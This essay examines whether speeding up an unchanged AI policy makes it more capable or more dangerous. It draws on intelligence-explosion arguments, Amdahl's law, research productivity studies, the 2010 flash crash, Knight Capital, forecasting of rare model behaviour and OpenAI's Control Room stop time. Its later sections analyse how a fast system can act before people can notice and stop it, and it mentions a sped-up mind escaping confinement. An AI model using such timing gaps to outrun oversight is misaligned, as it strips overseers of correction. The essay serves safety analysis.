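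Giving engineers faster computers speeds up progress much less than making the engineers themselves faster. Yudkowsky guesses that if the chip company Intel had received computers from ten years in the future, with no other knowledge from that time, its doubling time would have changed by only a month or so, because its engineers would still have thought at human speed. If the engineers themselves ran on chips six doublings ahead, progress would be 64 times as fast.

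To get this result, Yudkowsky has to assume that everyone involved, including the customers and investors, runs on the new chips, and that robots supply sensors and manipulators that speed up as well. He calls the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic" and offers it only to illustrate feedback. He also complains that it avoids the interesting part of the problem, because it deals with faster minds and not smarter ones. Chalmers notes that by then Yudkowsky no longer endorsed the argument from hardware trends in his 1996 article.

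Difficulties that more thinking can overcome only slightly weaken the argument. If the engineers need ten subjective years to find the next breakthrough, the delay lasts less than two months at 64 times human speed. Faster thinking does not shorten physical delays, such as the year it might take to build a factory.

Neither Chalmers nor Yudkowsky calculates how a fixed delay changes the series, but it is easy to do. Suppose the first doubling still takes two years, but building and testing take the same amount of time in every doubling. The rest of the time goes to design work, which takes half as long with each doubling.

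| Part of each doubling that never speeds up | Years to a thousandfold speedup | Years to a millionfold speedup | Doubling time in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 4.0 | Shrinks towards zero |
| One month | 4.7 | 5.5 | One month |
| Three months | 6.0 | 8.5 | Three months |
| One year | 12 | 22 | One year |
| All two years | 20 | 40 | Two years |

Any fixed delay removes the infinity, just as Amdahl's law limits the gain from speeding up only part of a job. With one month of building and testing, designers would still become a million times faster in five and a half years, which would be an explosion by any ordinary standard. With one year, it would take 22 years, about half as long as with no feedback.

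Hutter assumes that the fast designers would also produce better factory machines, which would build still better ones at an accelerating pace. That would shorten the delay, but he doesn't estimate by how much. The laws of physics would still limit speed. Chalmers accepts this, but replies that human brains are probably nowhere near the limit, so speed could rise far beyond the human level before growth stopped.

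Experiments also cause fixed delays. The technology writer Kevin Kelly points out that nobody can hurry a cell's metabolism, and that physicists, however clever, need a collider to learn about subatomic particles. A computer model of a cell can run at any speed, but someone has to check it against real cells, which takes calendar time. On his site, The Technium, Kelly uses "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve such problems, and he lists ageing, cancer and nuclear fusion among the problems that need more than intelligence.

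Yudkowsky's story suggests that fast minds could learn more from each experiment than we do, and so need fewer experiments. That would loosen Kelly's constraint but not remove it. The case for speed is strongest in fields the constraint would barely affect, such as mathematics, which needs hardly any experiments, and programming, where most tests can run on the same computer that writes the program.

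Chalmers's main argument, for the intelligence explosion, gives speed a smaller role. In his example, each generation of machines is twice as fast as the last and 10 percent more intelligent. After twenty generations the machines would be a million times faster and, if intelligence can be multiplied this way, between six and seven times as intelligent. The gain in speed cuts the time for twenty generations from forty years to just under four. The growth in intelligence comes from better designs with or without that gain, and speed only determines how soon it happens.

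### What the fast minds have besides speed

Every fast mind in these arguments can learn and decides for itself what to work on next. Vinge's prisoner works on one problem for years and builds on earlier ideas. Bostrom's emulation must remember the books it reads to write a thesis, and the chip designers begin each generation with what they learned from the last.

These minds follow a fixed policy only in the sense that a person's brain does from the first day of school to retirement. The rule stays the same while the memory it draws on keeps growing. "The same policy, a million times faster" could describe either such a mind or a program that starts afresh with every task, but the arguments of Vinge, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Chalmers apply only to the mind that learns.

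Suppose Vinge's prisoner forgot everything overnight. A million days would still pass for every day outside, but the prisoner would start over each day and could never finish a plan that took two days to work out. But if a single day's thought had one chance in a hundred thousand of producing a complete plan, the prisoner would succeed after about two and a half hours of outside time on average. This requires the prisoner to think somewhat differently each day, since identical reasoning would fail the same way every time. A prisoner who could leave notes would recover much of the lost memory.

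Now suppose Bostrom's emulation could remember but never chose its own tasks. At ten thousand times human speed, it would finish a day's assignment in about three seconds and then wait for the next one. If people wrote the assignments, its output would depend mostly on how fast they could write them. It could keep working at full speed only if something else, such as another program, supplied it with tasks.

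The larger claims also fail if the system can't learn. A designer that couldn't learn from the previous chip would produce the same design again, only sooner, so the speed explosion would stop after one round. A fast mind also couldn't build a better one unless it already knew how.

Running the same policy faster only lets it do what it could already do, sooner and more often, but that can still matter a great deal. A system that already has a dangerous skill could use it thousands of times in an afternoon, and one that makes good decisions too late could start to win contests it used to lose.

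## The case that a limited policy stays limited at any speed

People who doubt that speed adds much to an AI's abilities have two separate arguments. The first is that a system that would never find a good answer slowly will not find it quickly either. The second is that even an excellent system has to wait for events in the world, which don't speed up when it thinks faster. Either argument can hold without the other. A chess program that searches to depth six makes the same weak moves even if its opponent replies at once, and a brilliant chemist running at a million times human speed would still have to wait for a reaction to finish.

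### A thousand years of a dog's life

Vinge gives the best-known example of the argument that speed doesn't remove a policy's limits. He imagines a dog's mind running at very high speed and asks, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" At a millionfold speedup, the thousand years would pass in under nine hours. Vinge evidently thinks the answer is no, which is why he calls a mind that is merely fast "weakly superhuman". He still expects a sped-up human prisoner to escape.

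The example appeals to intuition, since nobody has run a dog's mind on a computer. The fact that dogs haven't learned algebra doesn't tell us what a single dog could learn in a thousand years. Several hundred million dogs are alive at any time, so together they accumulate a billion years of experience every few years, but each one starts again as a puppy. Differences between species are better evidence. Hutter observes that people are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, without simply being faster, even if nobody can say exactly what makes the difference. Our distant ancestors probably had minds no better than a dog's, and their descendants reached human insight because natural selection changed the brain, not because the old brain had more time.

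The dog example suggests that speed is not enough for some minds, but it doesn't show how capable a mind must be before speed is enough. Bostrom replied to the sceptic that a fast mind could do the research needed to build a better one. A human engineer may be able to do that research, though a dog can't.

### Perfect tic-tac-toe

Writing in 2012, Hutter leaves open whether the faster of two programs with identical behaviour is more intelligent, but he considers what would follow if it is not. If progress in AI has come mainly from better hardware, speed has nothing to do with intelligence, and people are truly intelligent, then machines as intelligent as people might still be a long way off. Hutter calls this "a lot of ifs".

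Hutter also suggests that if intelligence had an upper limit and minds had reached it, they could differ only in speed and in the information available to them. If people were not far below that limit, they could understand the fast minds by recording them and playing the recording in slow motion. The same test works for a limited policy. A slow-motion recording of a depth-six chess player sped up a million times would show ordinary depth-six chess.

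Hutter imagines a world consisting only of tic-tac-toe games, where the goal is to win or at least not lose. Several strategies are perfect, and programs can learn them by playing against themselves. Nobody in that world can behave more intelligently than a perfect player, so even an unlimited increase in speed would not make such a player more intelligent.

Chess also has a perfect strategy: search every line of play to the end of the game. No computer in our universe could do this, so a chess program can keep getting closer to perfection without reaching it. The real world is far richer than chess, and Hutter is unsure whether intelligence has an upper limit there. He and a colleague defined a measure of intelligence, from zero to one, that averages an agent's performance over all possible environments and gives more weight to simpler ones. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest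 possible score, but no computer can run it. Hutter doubts that people are close to the top of this scale but can't rule it out. If they are, even machines with enormous computing power would be somewhat more intelligent than people, but not incomprehensibly so.

The game itself limits how well anyone can play tic-tac-toe, so even a better mind can't exceed that limit. The dog is limited by its own mind, and a person can easily do better. A faster machine removes neither limit, but a different policy could remove the dog's.

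### Policies that more speed cannot improve

The argument about policies clearly applies to systems that stop improving, repeat themselves or can't store what they learn. Hutter notes that some algorithms find the best possible answer to simple search and planning problems if they have unlimited computing power. On more realistic problems, which usually involve learning, they level off below the best answer. A faster machine brings such an algorithm to its plateau sooner but doesn't raise the plateau.

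*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes an AI system whose progress partly plateaued. The system generates scientific ideas by building a network of linked concepts, and researchers ran it for up to 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, new concepts no longer took the network any further from its starting point, though the system still added concepts and found new long-range connections between them. On a machine ten times as fast, the same system would reach that limit in a tenth of the time and then keep connecting ideas within the territory it had already covered. DeBardeleben suggests that a new starting point or an experiment may then be more useful than another round.

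A deterministic program that keeps no memory between runs always gives the same answer to the same question, so asking it a million times is no better than asking once. If its answers vary by chance, more attempts can help, but only up to a limit.

A system that can't store what it learns can do only what fits into one session. Letting it keep notes would remove much of this limit without changing the policy. So the argument works only if the policy is fixed and also can't build on its own results.

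Vinge's picture of an ageing mind as a repeating tape loop has an exact counterpart in computing. A machine with *b* bits of memory can be in 2^*b* different states. If it receives no new input and involves no chance, it must return to an earlier state within 2^*b* steps, and from then on it repeats itself. With ten bits of memory, this happens within 1,024 steps. With 300 bits, the number of possible states exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, so in practice the machine may never repeat a state. A computer's limits therefore usually come from how its program uses memory rather than how much it has.

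### Thinking about cancer

The argument about the world applies even to a mind with none of these limits. In The Technium's *Thinkism*, Kevin Kelly quotes a scenario for the first days of a smarter-than-human AI. The AI takes over the internet's unused computing power within hours and works out how artificial proteins fold in a few hours more. It then emails orders to a dozen laboratories, and two days later a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine, which can build better machines. Kelly himself expects "not much" to happen the day after such an AI appears.

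Kelly thinks the scenario of instant discovery confuses intelligence with work. Thinking about what a cancer experiment might show doesn't reveal the result, and the experiment still takes time. He accepts that the AI in this scenario would speed up science, perhaps significantly, and that it would ask questions no person would ask. He argues that there is a limit to how fast progress can go, but he doesn't say where it lies.

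Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, helps to estimate it. Suppose thinking takes up a share *f* of a project's time, and that the thinking becomes *s* times faster while everything else stays the same. The whole project then runs faster by the factor

*S* = 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If thinking takes 80 percent of a project's time and becomes a thousand times faster, the project runs about 5 times faster. If thinking takes 99 percent, the same speedup makes the project run about 91 times faster. The table gives the overall speedup for other cases.

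| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 999 |

If 80 percent of a ten-year project is thinking, a thousandfold speedup reduces eight years of thought to three days, but the other two years remain. Raising the speedup to a millionfold saves only those three days. If 99 percent of the project is thinking, a thousandfold speedup shortens it from ten years to 40 days, which outsiders would see as revolutionary.

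The formula assumes that the faster thinker needs just as many experiments as before. This is true of a fixed policy, which runs the same experiments in the same order at any speed. A system that used its extra speed to deliberate might need fewer. If, in the 80 percent case, it thought ten times as much and could therefore skip half of the other work, the project would run about 9.3 times faster instead of 5.

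Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a search for existing drugs that might treat scarring of the liver. Gary Peltz, a researcher at Stanford, chose two drugs, and the company's Co-Scientist system chose three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. Five drugs are a very small sample, and the company is describing its own product. But if the result is typical, the gain came from better judgment. A faster researcher with Peltz's judgment would have sent the same two drugs to the laboratory sooner, and they would still have failed.

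### A room where a year passes in a day

In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, Gwern Branwen examines the value of speed using a fictional room from the Japanese cartoon *Dragon Ball Z*. The room's door opens once a day, and between openings a year passes for the two people inside, a 365-fold speedup. Branwen asks how people could use such a room in the real world and finds surprisingly few uses.

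The people in the room can't leave early or contact anyone outside, and they have only what they brought with them. A researcher whose laptop fails, or who needs a reply to an email, may have to wait until the door opens. With no colleagues to object, the researcher could also waste months on a mistake. Everyone inside ages a year for each year they spend there. You could come out with a dozen doctorates after only a few weeks had passed outside, but you would have spent the best years of your life in something like a prison cell.

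The room is most useful for self-contained work where a head start is worth a lot of money. A hedge fund could send in its analysts for a year and beat its competitors to the results. Google could send in its Android programmers, who would return a day later with a year's worth of improvements. But as Branwen points out, citing Amdahl's law, other people would still have to test, review and distribute those improvements at normal speed.

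Some of the other uses Branwen lists need hardly any thought. The room could age wine, or show within about 27 years whether a clock can run for ten thousand years. It could also speed up experiments on ageing in monkeys, which he thinks might be revolutionary if the results were useful. These uses work because the room speeds up the things inside it as well as the people. A faster computer doesn't speed up the things around it, so it wouldn't help with the experiments Kelly has in mind.

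Branwen argues that software such as an emulated human brain would escape most of the room's disadvantages, so he doesn't conclude that speed is worth little. The software could stay connected to the internet, although at 365 times human speed a web page that loads in one second would seem to take six minutes. While it waited, it could work on something else or slow itself down. It would rely on power plants and factories outside, it would have options that a person lacks, and it would not age. Branwen suspects that people who dismiss speed are picturing a mind shut in the room.

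This reply works well against the objections about isolation and ageing, but less well against Kelly's. A mind can keep busy by switching between a hundred medical projects, but each project still takes as long as its slowest experiment. A narrow policy also can't find other useful work to switch to unless somebody supplies the tasks.

### Slow people as the bottleneck

In a long footnote, Branwen argues that Amdahl's law gives companies a reason to replace the people who use specialised AI tools, though others use the law to argue that people won't be replaced. He is answering the view that companies will have little reason to replace these people because specialised tools will always beat a general AI at any given task. As the tools get faster, he replies, the person using them takes up a growing share of the time, eventually nearly all of it. An AI that is even slightly better than the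 person at using the tools then becomes very attractive, even if it can't match any tool at that tool's own job.

Suppose people do 20 percent of a project and software does the rest. However fast the software becomes, the project can't run more than five times faster. If software a thousand times faster also takes over the human share, the whole project runs a thousand times faster, which is 200 times the previous limit. Branwen points to high-frequency trading, where firms have already taken people out of individual decisions because people are too slow to compete.

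Whether a bottleneck will last therefore depends on what causes it. A company can replace a slow reviewer with software if it is willing to trust the software, but it can't replace a cell's growth that way. DeBardeleben similarly argues that machines that reason well should also make it easier to choose questions and check answers, so the lasting limits are things that reasoning can't supply, such as a measurement that nobody has made or the authority of an institution that is accountable for a decision.

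### Where the work piles up

Recent studies of programmers and scientists give some idea of how much work lies outside the steps that AI speeds up. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Autocomplete tools raised coding activity by 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total gain to 140 percent, and agents that work alone brought it to 180 percent.

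The gain shrank as the work moved towards a finished product. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan School of Management) that developers with AI tools started only 50 percent more projects and made 30 percent more releases than those without. More new apps appeared in the major app stores, but total downloads and reviews did not rise to match. The researchers blame the human steps between writing code and releasing it, such as reviewing changes. Under Amdahl's law, a 2.8-fold gain in coding would give a 1.3-fold gain in releases if coding made up about 36 percent of the work. This is only a rough guide, because writing more code is not the same as writing it faster, and the researchers did not estimate how agents that work alone affect releases.

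Demirer and colleagues also estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. At zero, the two would have to be used in fixed proportions, so extra AI would be useless without extra human effort. In the standard textbook model, with an elasticity of 0.25 and half the initial cost going to each, even unlimited AI effort would raise output by only 26 percent.

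Science shows a similar pattern. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as physical experiments. A growing backlog of untested hypotheses was reported by 41 percent, and fewer reported a shrinking one. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that without major investment in laboratories, making hypotheses easier to generate will "merely shift the backlog to the laboratory bench".

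Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the survey recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted too many frequent AI users. Codreanu acknowledges in an interview in Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026) that the survey didn't examine the quality of the untested hypotheses. Their quality would determine whether a longer list of them is a reason to build more laboratories or a sign that AI has mostly created more work.

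Both studies measured people using AI tools that differed in more than speed, so neither measured a fixed policy running faster. An agent that works on its own, for example, differs from autocomplete in more than speed. The studies can show which steps currently hold projects back, and those steps would also hold back an unchanged AI model on faster chips. They can't show how much such a speedup would achieve by itself, or how the limits will change as companies reorganise. Cerebras's test of GPT-5.6 Sol comes closer to isolating the effect of speed, because it ran the same model at two speeds. But it used benchmark tasks, which don't have to wait for a cell to grow or a customer to download an app.

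AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, provides a longer-running test. Finding a protein's shape used to take months or years in a laboratory. In July 2021, DeepMind released free predictions for hundreds of thousands of proteins, often nearly as accurate as experimental results. This is similar to one step of the scenario that Kelly dismissed, though AlphaFold2 dealt with existing proteins, not the design of new ones. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein compared research on proteins whose shape had been unknown with research on those that laboratories had already solved. NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026) reports that publications about the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25 percent relative to the others, and by more than 35 percent by 2024.

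Hill and Stein found no significant shift in early drug research towards proteins with newly predicted shapes. They suggest that drug research may follow once scientists establish which of these proteins matter in disease. Their data end in 2024, so they can't tell a long delay from a lasting limit. Laboratories kept determining protein shapes by experiment at the same rate, often using AlphaFold's predictions as a starting point. Predicting a protein's shape now took little effort, and research built on the predictions within a few years, but the next steps still took time.

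Mathematics has far fewer of these delays. DeBardeleben describes a public table of the largest known networks that satisfy certain limits on their connections. Each of its 126 entries is a record that a computer can check exactly. Between January and early October 2026, researchers replaced records 192 times across 80 of the entries. DeBardeleben cautions that earlier reporting is incomplete and that the timing doesn't prove AI caused the increase. Even if AI did cause it, the new systems may be better at finding networks and not just faster.

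People can become the bottleneck in mathematics too. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts after giving an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems, and mathematicians had to review, correct and absorb the results. Thang Luong, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects "proof indigestion" as AI produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them. He wants automated checking to become standard, which would remove people from much of the reviewing, in line with Branwen's argument.

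## The case that speed is dangerous even when nothing gets smarter

When human review is slow, AI-written proofs wait for mathematicians to check them, but a factory or trading program keeps acting unchecked unless its owners have set it up to wait. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warns about this problem in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), and his warning applies even to machines that are not clever.

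Wiener grants that people can probably come to understand any machine they build. But understanding it may take them longer than the machine needs to do its work, and criticism that comes after the work is finished can't prevent anything. A machine can therefore escape correction without being more intelligent than people, if it acts before they can judge what it is doing.

### The bottle factory

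One of Wiener's examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Its owner may go bankrupt because of the unsaleable bottles it makes before anyone realises that production should have stopped six months earlier. The factory can do this damage without learning or planning, and without being fast by a computer's standards, because it makes bottles faster than news of the market reaches its owner.

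An off switch is not enough to prevent this, because someone who doesn't know what a machine is doing can't tell when to stop it. Wiener compares the machine's owner to a patient with ataxia, who can't stand up because his muscles work but send back no information about his body's position.

Wiener doesn't put this into a formula, but a simple one captures it. If a system takes *r* actions per second, the number of actions between the moment it goes wrong and the moment it stops is

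*N* = *r* × (time to notice + time to decide + time for the stop to take effect)

A speedup raises *r* but doesn't change how long people take to notice a problem, decide what to do and stop the system. A system that runs a hundred times faster will therefore take a hundred times as many wrong actions before people stop it, unless they respond a hundred times faster too.

These extra actions do lasting harm only if the instructions were wrong and nobody can undo the results. Wiener's advice follows from this. If people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, because its action is "so fast and irrevocable", they had better be quite sure they have given it the purpose they really want.

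Wiener also worried about machines that learn. He reported that checkers programs could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of training, using tactics nobody had foreseen. Those programs got better at the game, so they aren't a case of speed alone. Two accidents on US financial markets are better tests, because the programs that set them off followed simple rules and did not learn.

### The flash crash of 2010

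At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The program aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, describes what happened next by quoting a joint report from two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes while the price fell rapidly. By 2:45:28, the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day. The fall spread to individual shares and funds. Between 2:40 and 3 p.m., more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60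 percent away from their 2:40 level. Most prices had recovered by 3:08, and exchanges later cancelled some of the trades.

The program's instructions were clearly poor. Because they tied its selling to recent volume, any burst of trading by others made it sell faster, even if the burst was a reaction to its own sales. A rule that slowed its selling when the price dropped would have avoided this while running on the same computer.

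The pace of the sale probably mattered too. According to the joint report, the same company had once before sold 75,000 contracts in a day, but over more than five hours. The 6 May sale took about 20 minutes. The two sales differed in more than speed, though, because the earlier one combined manual trading with programs that did take price and time into account.

The fast sale was so disruptive partly because many of the traders who buy E-minis during the day plan to sell them again within hours and won't hold many at once. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these intermediaries' combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts. Most of the 75,000 contracts therefore had to go to other buyers, who have much more time to arrive during a five-hour sale than during a 20-minute one.

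Kirilenko and colleagues compared the trading of the fastest of these intermediaries, the high-frequency traders, with price movements second by second. They found the same relationship during the crash as on the three days before, whereas the slower market makers changed their behaviour. This is a statistical pattern, not an inspection of anyone's code, but it suggests that the fastest programs kept to their usual policy while prices collapsed.

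Researchers still disagree about the rest of the explanation. According to one study cited by Kirilenko and colleagues, the usual link between the price of E-minis and that of a matching fund may have broken down. Another study they cite connects the worst prices among funds to the splitting of their trading across many venues. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner at the time, said that no one factor was responsible. Speed was one cause among several, and the crash is weak evidence that speed alone would have been enough.

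### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The second accident is easier to analyse because it began inside one company. Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the firm used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the exchanges. The router still contained a function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally had a counter that stopped it once an order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

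In late July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on an old function called Power Peg. On 1 August, orders with this switch reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market without registering that it had already filled the incoming ones.

As a result, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks within 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 trades per second. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $170,000 per second.

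A router running the same faulty code a hundred times slower would have made about 40,000 trades in that time. If the loss had shrunk in proportion, it would have been less than $5 million. Knight could have survived that, since it had survived losing nearly $7.5 million in a different software accident the previous October. The SEC concludes more generally that, without appropriate controls, the speed of automated trading can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

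But faster reactions alone would not have saved the firm. Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error. Nobody acted on them, because Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff didn't generally read them. After the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up, but the monitoring screen didn't display the firm's limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Another part of Knight's software had registered that the orders were complete but didn't pass this on to the router, a failure that closely resembles that of Wiener's patient with ataxia.

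The staff then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers as well. The router stayed connected to the market throughout, and the SEC criticised Knight for giving its technicians no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

An automatic limit could have stopped the trading almost at once. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The firm built up about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both shares bought and shares sold short, and at the average rate it passed $2 million in about one second.

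Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case under a 2010 rule that requires brokers to control such risks (SEC, 2013). The faulty code made an error certain that morning, and the router's speed and the missing limit determined how much it cost.

### Do trading halts work?

The usual remedy for runaway trading is to pause the market. In the flash crash, the exchange's automatic safeguard against self-reinforcing price falls stopped E-mini trading for five seconds at 2:45:28. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, and an auction then set a new starting price. Prices stabilised as soon as trading resumed, and the E-mini began to recover shortly afterwards.

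The halt probably helped by interrupting the selling and letting buy orders collect. It was too short to restore human judgment, since nobody can work out what is happening to a market in five seconds. Even this explanation is uncertain, because there is no way to know what prices would have done without the pause. The halt also covered only the E-mini. Some individual shares and funds kept falling after the E-mini began to rise, because they still had few buyers.

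*Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings* called for "deep breath mechanisms", a more standardised system of brief trading halts when prices swing too much.

Trading halts can also backfire. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 percent fall. The market hit both limits on the rule's first day. Three days later it hit them again, within half an hour of opening, and the authorities suspended the rule. A common explanation is that traders saw the halt coming and rushed to sell before it could lock them in.

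### One serious error in a million actions

The flash crash and the Knight accident each began with one fault. Speed also affects how often faults occur. Suppose a system makes one serious error per million actions, at random, and takes 10,000 actions a day. The chance of at least one error on a given day is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.01

or about 1 percent. If the same system runs a hundred times faster and has enough work to stay busy, it takes a million actions a day. The expected number of errors is then one per day, and the chance of at least one is 63 percent.

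| Speedup | Actions per day | Expected errors per day | Chance of at least one error in a day | Average wait between errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 100 days |
| 10 times | 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 10 days |
| 100 times | 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% | 1 day |
| 1,000 times | 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% | 2.4 hours |

But if the system has only a million actions to take, it will make one error on average at any speed, and running it faster only makes that error happen sooner. The expected number of errors rises when the owner uses the extra speed to do more work.

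The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, which they often aren't. A fixed policy that mishandles one kind of input will mishandle it every time, as Power Peg did. Suppose errors come in bursts of a thousand, and a burst starts once per billion actions. The average is still one error per million actions. At a million actions a day, the chance that a burst starts on any given day is 0.1 percent, so the system may run for years without trouble and then produce a thousand errors in a row.

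Speed also reduces the time people have to intervene. At 10,000 actions a day, a burst of a thousand takes 2.4 hours, and someone might well notice it and stop the system halfway through. At a million actions a day, the same burst takes 86 seconds.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

A company that tests a language model on a few thousand requests will usually miss a behaviour that appears once in a million. Jones and colleagues developed a way to predict such behaviour from small tests in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). Because a language model assigns a probability to every answer it could give, researchers can measure how likely a request is to produce a particular harmful answer, even if the model never gives it during the test. Jones and colleagues call this the request's elicitation probability.

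Most requests have a negligible elicitation probability, so the risk comes mainly from the few with the highest. Jones and colleagues found that the highest value in a sample rises predictably as the sample grows. Using the statistics of extreme events, they fit a curve to the top values in a small test and extended it to forecast the highest value among many more requests. Engineers use the same statistics to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels. In their experiments, Jones and colleagues' forecasts held for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested.

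This gives more information than an average error rate. Two models could each produce a dangerous answer once per million requests, but one might carry the same tiny risk on every request, while the other produces the dangerous answer every time for one request in a million and never for the others. The exposure calculation treats the two models alike, but anyone who finds the second model's bad request can use it repeatedly.

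The second model is also harder to forecast. If nothing in the test resembles the bad request, extrapolating the curve won't reveal it. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on how well the test requests represent later use. They suggest building the tests from past usage or a small trial release, then updating the forecast while the model is in service. The company could then estimate how much longer it can keep running the model at low risk.

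Such a forecast covers a certain number of requests, however quickly the model handles them. If it covers a year's worth at the current rate, a hundredfold speedup would use them up in less than four days, given enough demand. The company would need to repeat its checks that much sooner.

### What a model writes in 35 seconds

OpenAI has published a figure for the last of the three delays in the formula, the time a stop takes to work. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the models running on the company's research computers and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system is one of the precautions in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 statement that also covers closed test environments, alignment tests and monitoring.

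One instance of a model that generates 70 tokens per second writes 2,450 tokens, or about 1,800 words, in 35 seconds. At 1,000 tokens per second, roughly the speed of Spark, it writes 35,000 tokens in the same time, or about 26,000 words, which would take a person around two hours to read.

These figures don't include the time it takes to notice a problem and decide to act. The table adds two possible delays, the longer of which is how long Knight's router kept trading.

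| Time to notice and decide | Time until output stops | Tokens at 70 per second | Tokens at 1,000 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 seconds | 2,450 | 35,000 |
| 5 minutes | 5 min 35 s | 23,450 | 335,000 |
| 45 minutes | 45 min 35 s | 191,450 | 2,735,000 |

To keep the fast model to 2,450 tokens, OpenAI would have to stop it in under two and a half seconds. A shorter stopping time helps little if people are slow to reach a decision. Cutting it from 35 seconds to zero would reduce the tokens by about 10 percent in the second row and about 1 percent in the third.

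Token counts are a rough measure of danger because many tokens are reasoning, and nothing changes outside the model until it sends a message or runs a command. Unless the system holds irreversible commands for approval, a command of a few dozen tokens can delete a database, and a stop that takes 35 seconds comes too late at either speed. Stopping time matters most when harm builds up gradually, as Knight's losses did.

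OpenAI also designed Control Room to stop the models' output if Control Room itself breaks down. Knight's router, by contrast, kept trading unless somebody disconnected it. Stopping by default removes the human delay when the safety system fails, but it doesn't help when everything is running normally and nobody has noticed that the model is doing something wrong.

### Familiar attacks at a higher rate

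Cyberattacks in late 2026 give some evidence of what happens when familiar actions become faster and cheaper. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which warned about attackers who use AI agents. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and that organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. AI let attackers act faster, more persistently and on a larger scale, at lower cost.

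The NCSC also found that none of the weaknesses were new, and that the agents' tools offered no capability that a typical attacker lacks. This is close to Wiener's case. An organisation with an old, unrepaired flaw may have been safe for years because nobody got round to trying it. Once each attempt is quick and costs very little, someone probably will. The agency warned that AI leaves less margin for error to organisations that neglect basic security. It did not suggest that basic security measures have stopped working.

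The rise doesn't show the effect of speed alone. The NCSC attributes it largely to widely available attack software combined with either cheap, capable models that anyone can download or illegally resold access to commercial ones. An attacker who switches from working by hand to using an agent gains automation and lower costs as well as speed. The number of attackers may also have grown.

It is also unclear how long the attacks will stay familiar. In December the agency warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in the most advanced models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. If new models find weaknesses that earlier ones missed, the danger will come from better policies as well as faster ones.

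### If defenders speed up too

One objection is that defenders have the same technology. If a system and everything that checks it both run ten times faster, *r* rises tenfold, the three delays shrink to a tenth, and *N* stays the same. Knight's unused limit shows that a simple automatic check can keep up with a very fast program. In cybersecurity, defenders already use AI on a large scale. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, as saying that AI allows people to find and fix flaws "faster than ever". Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month.

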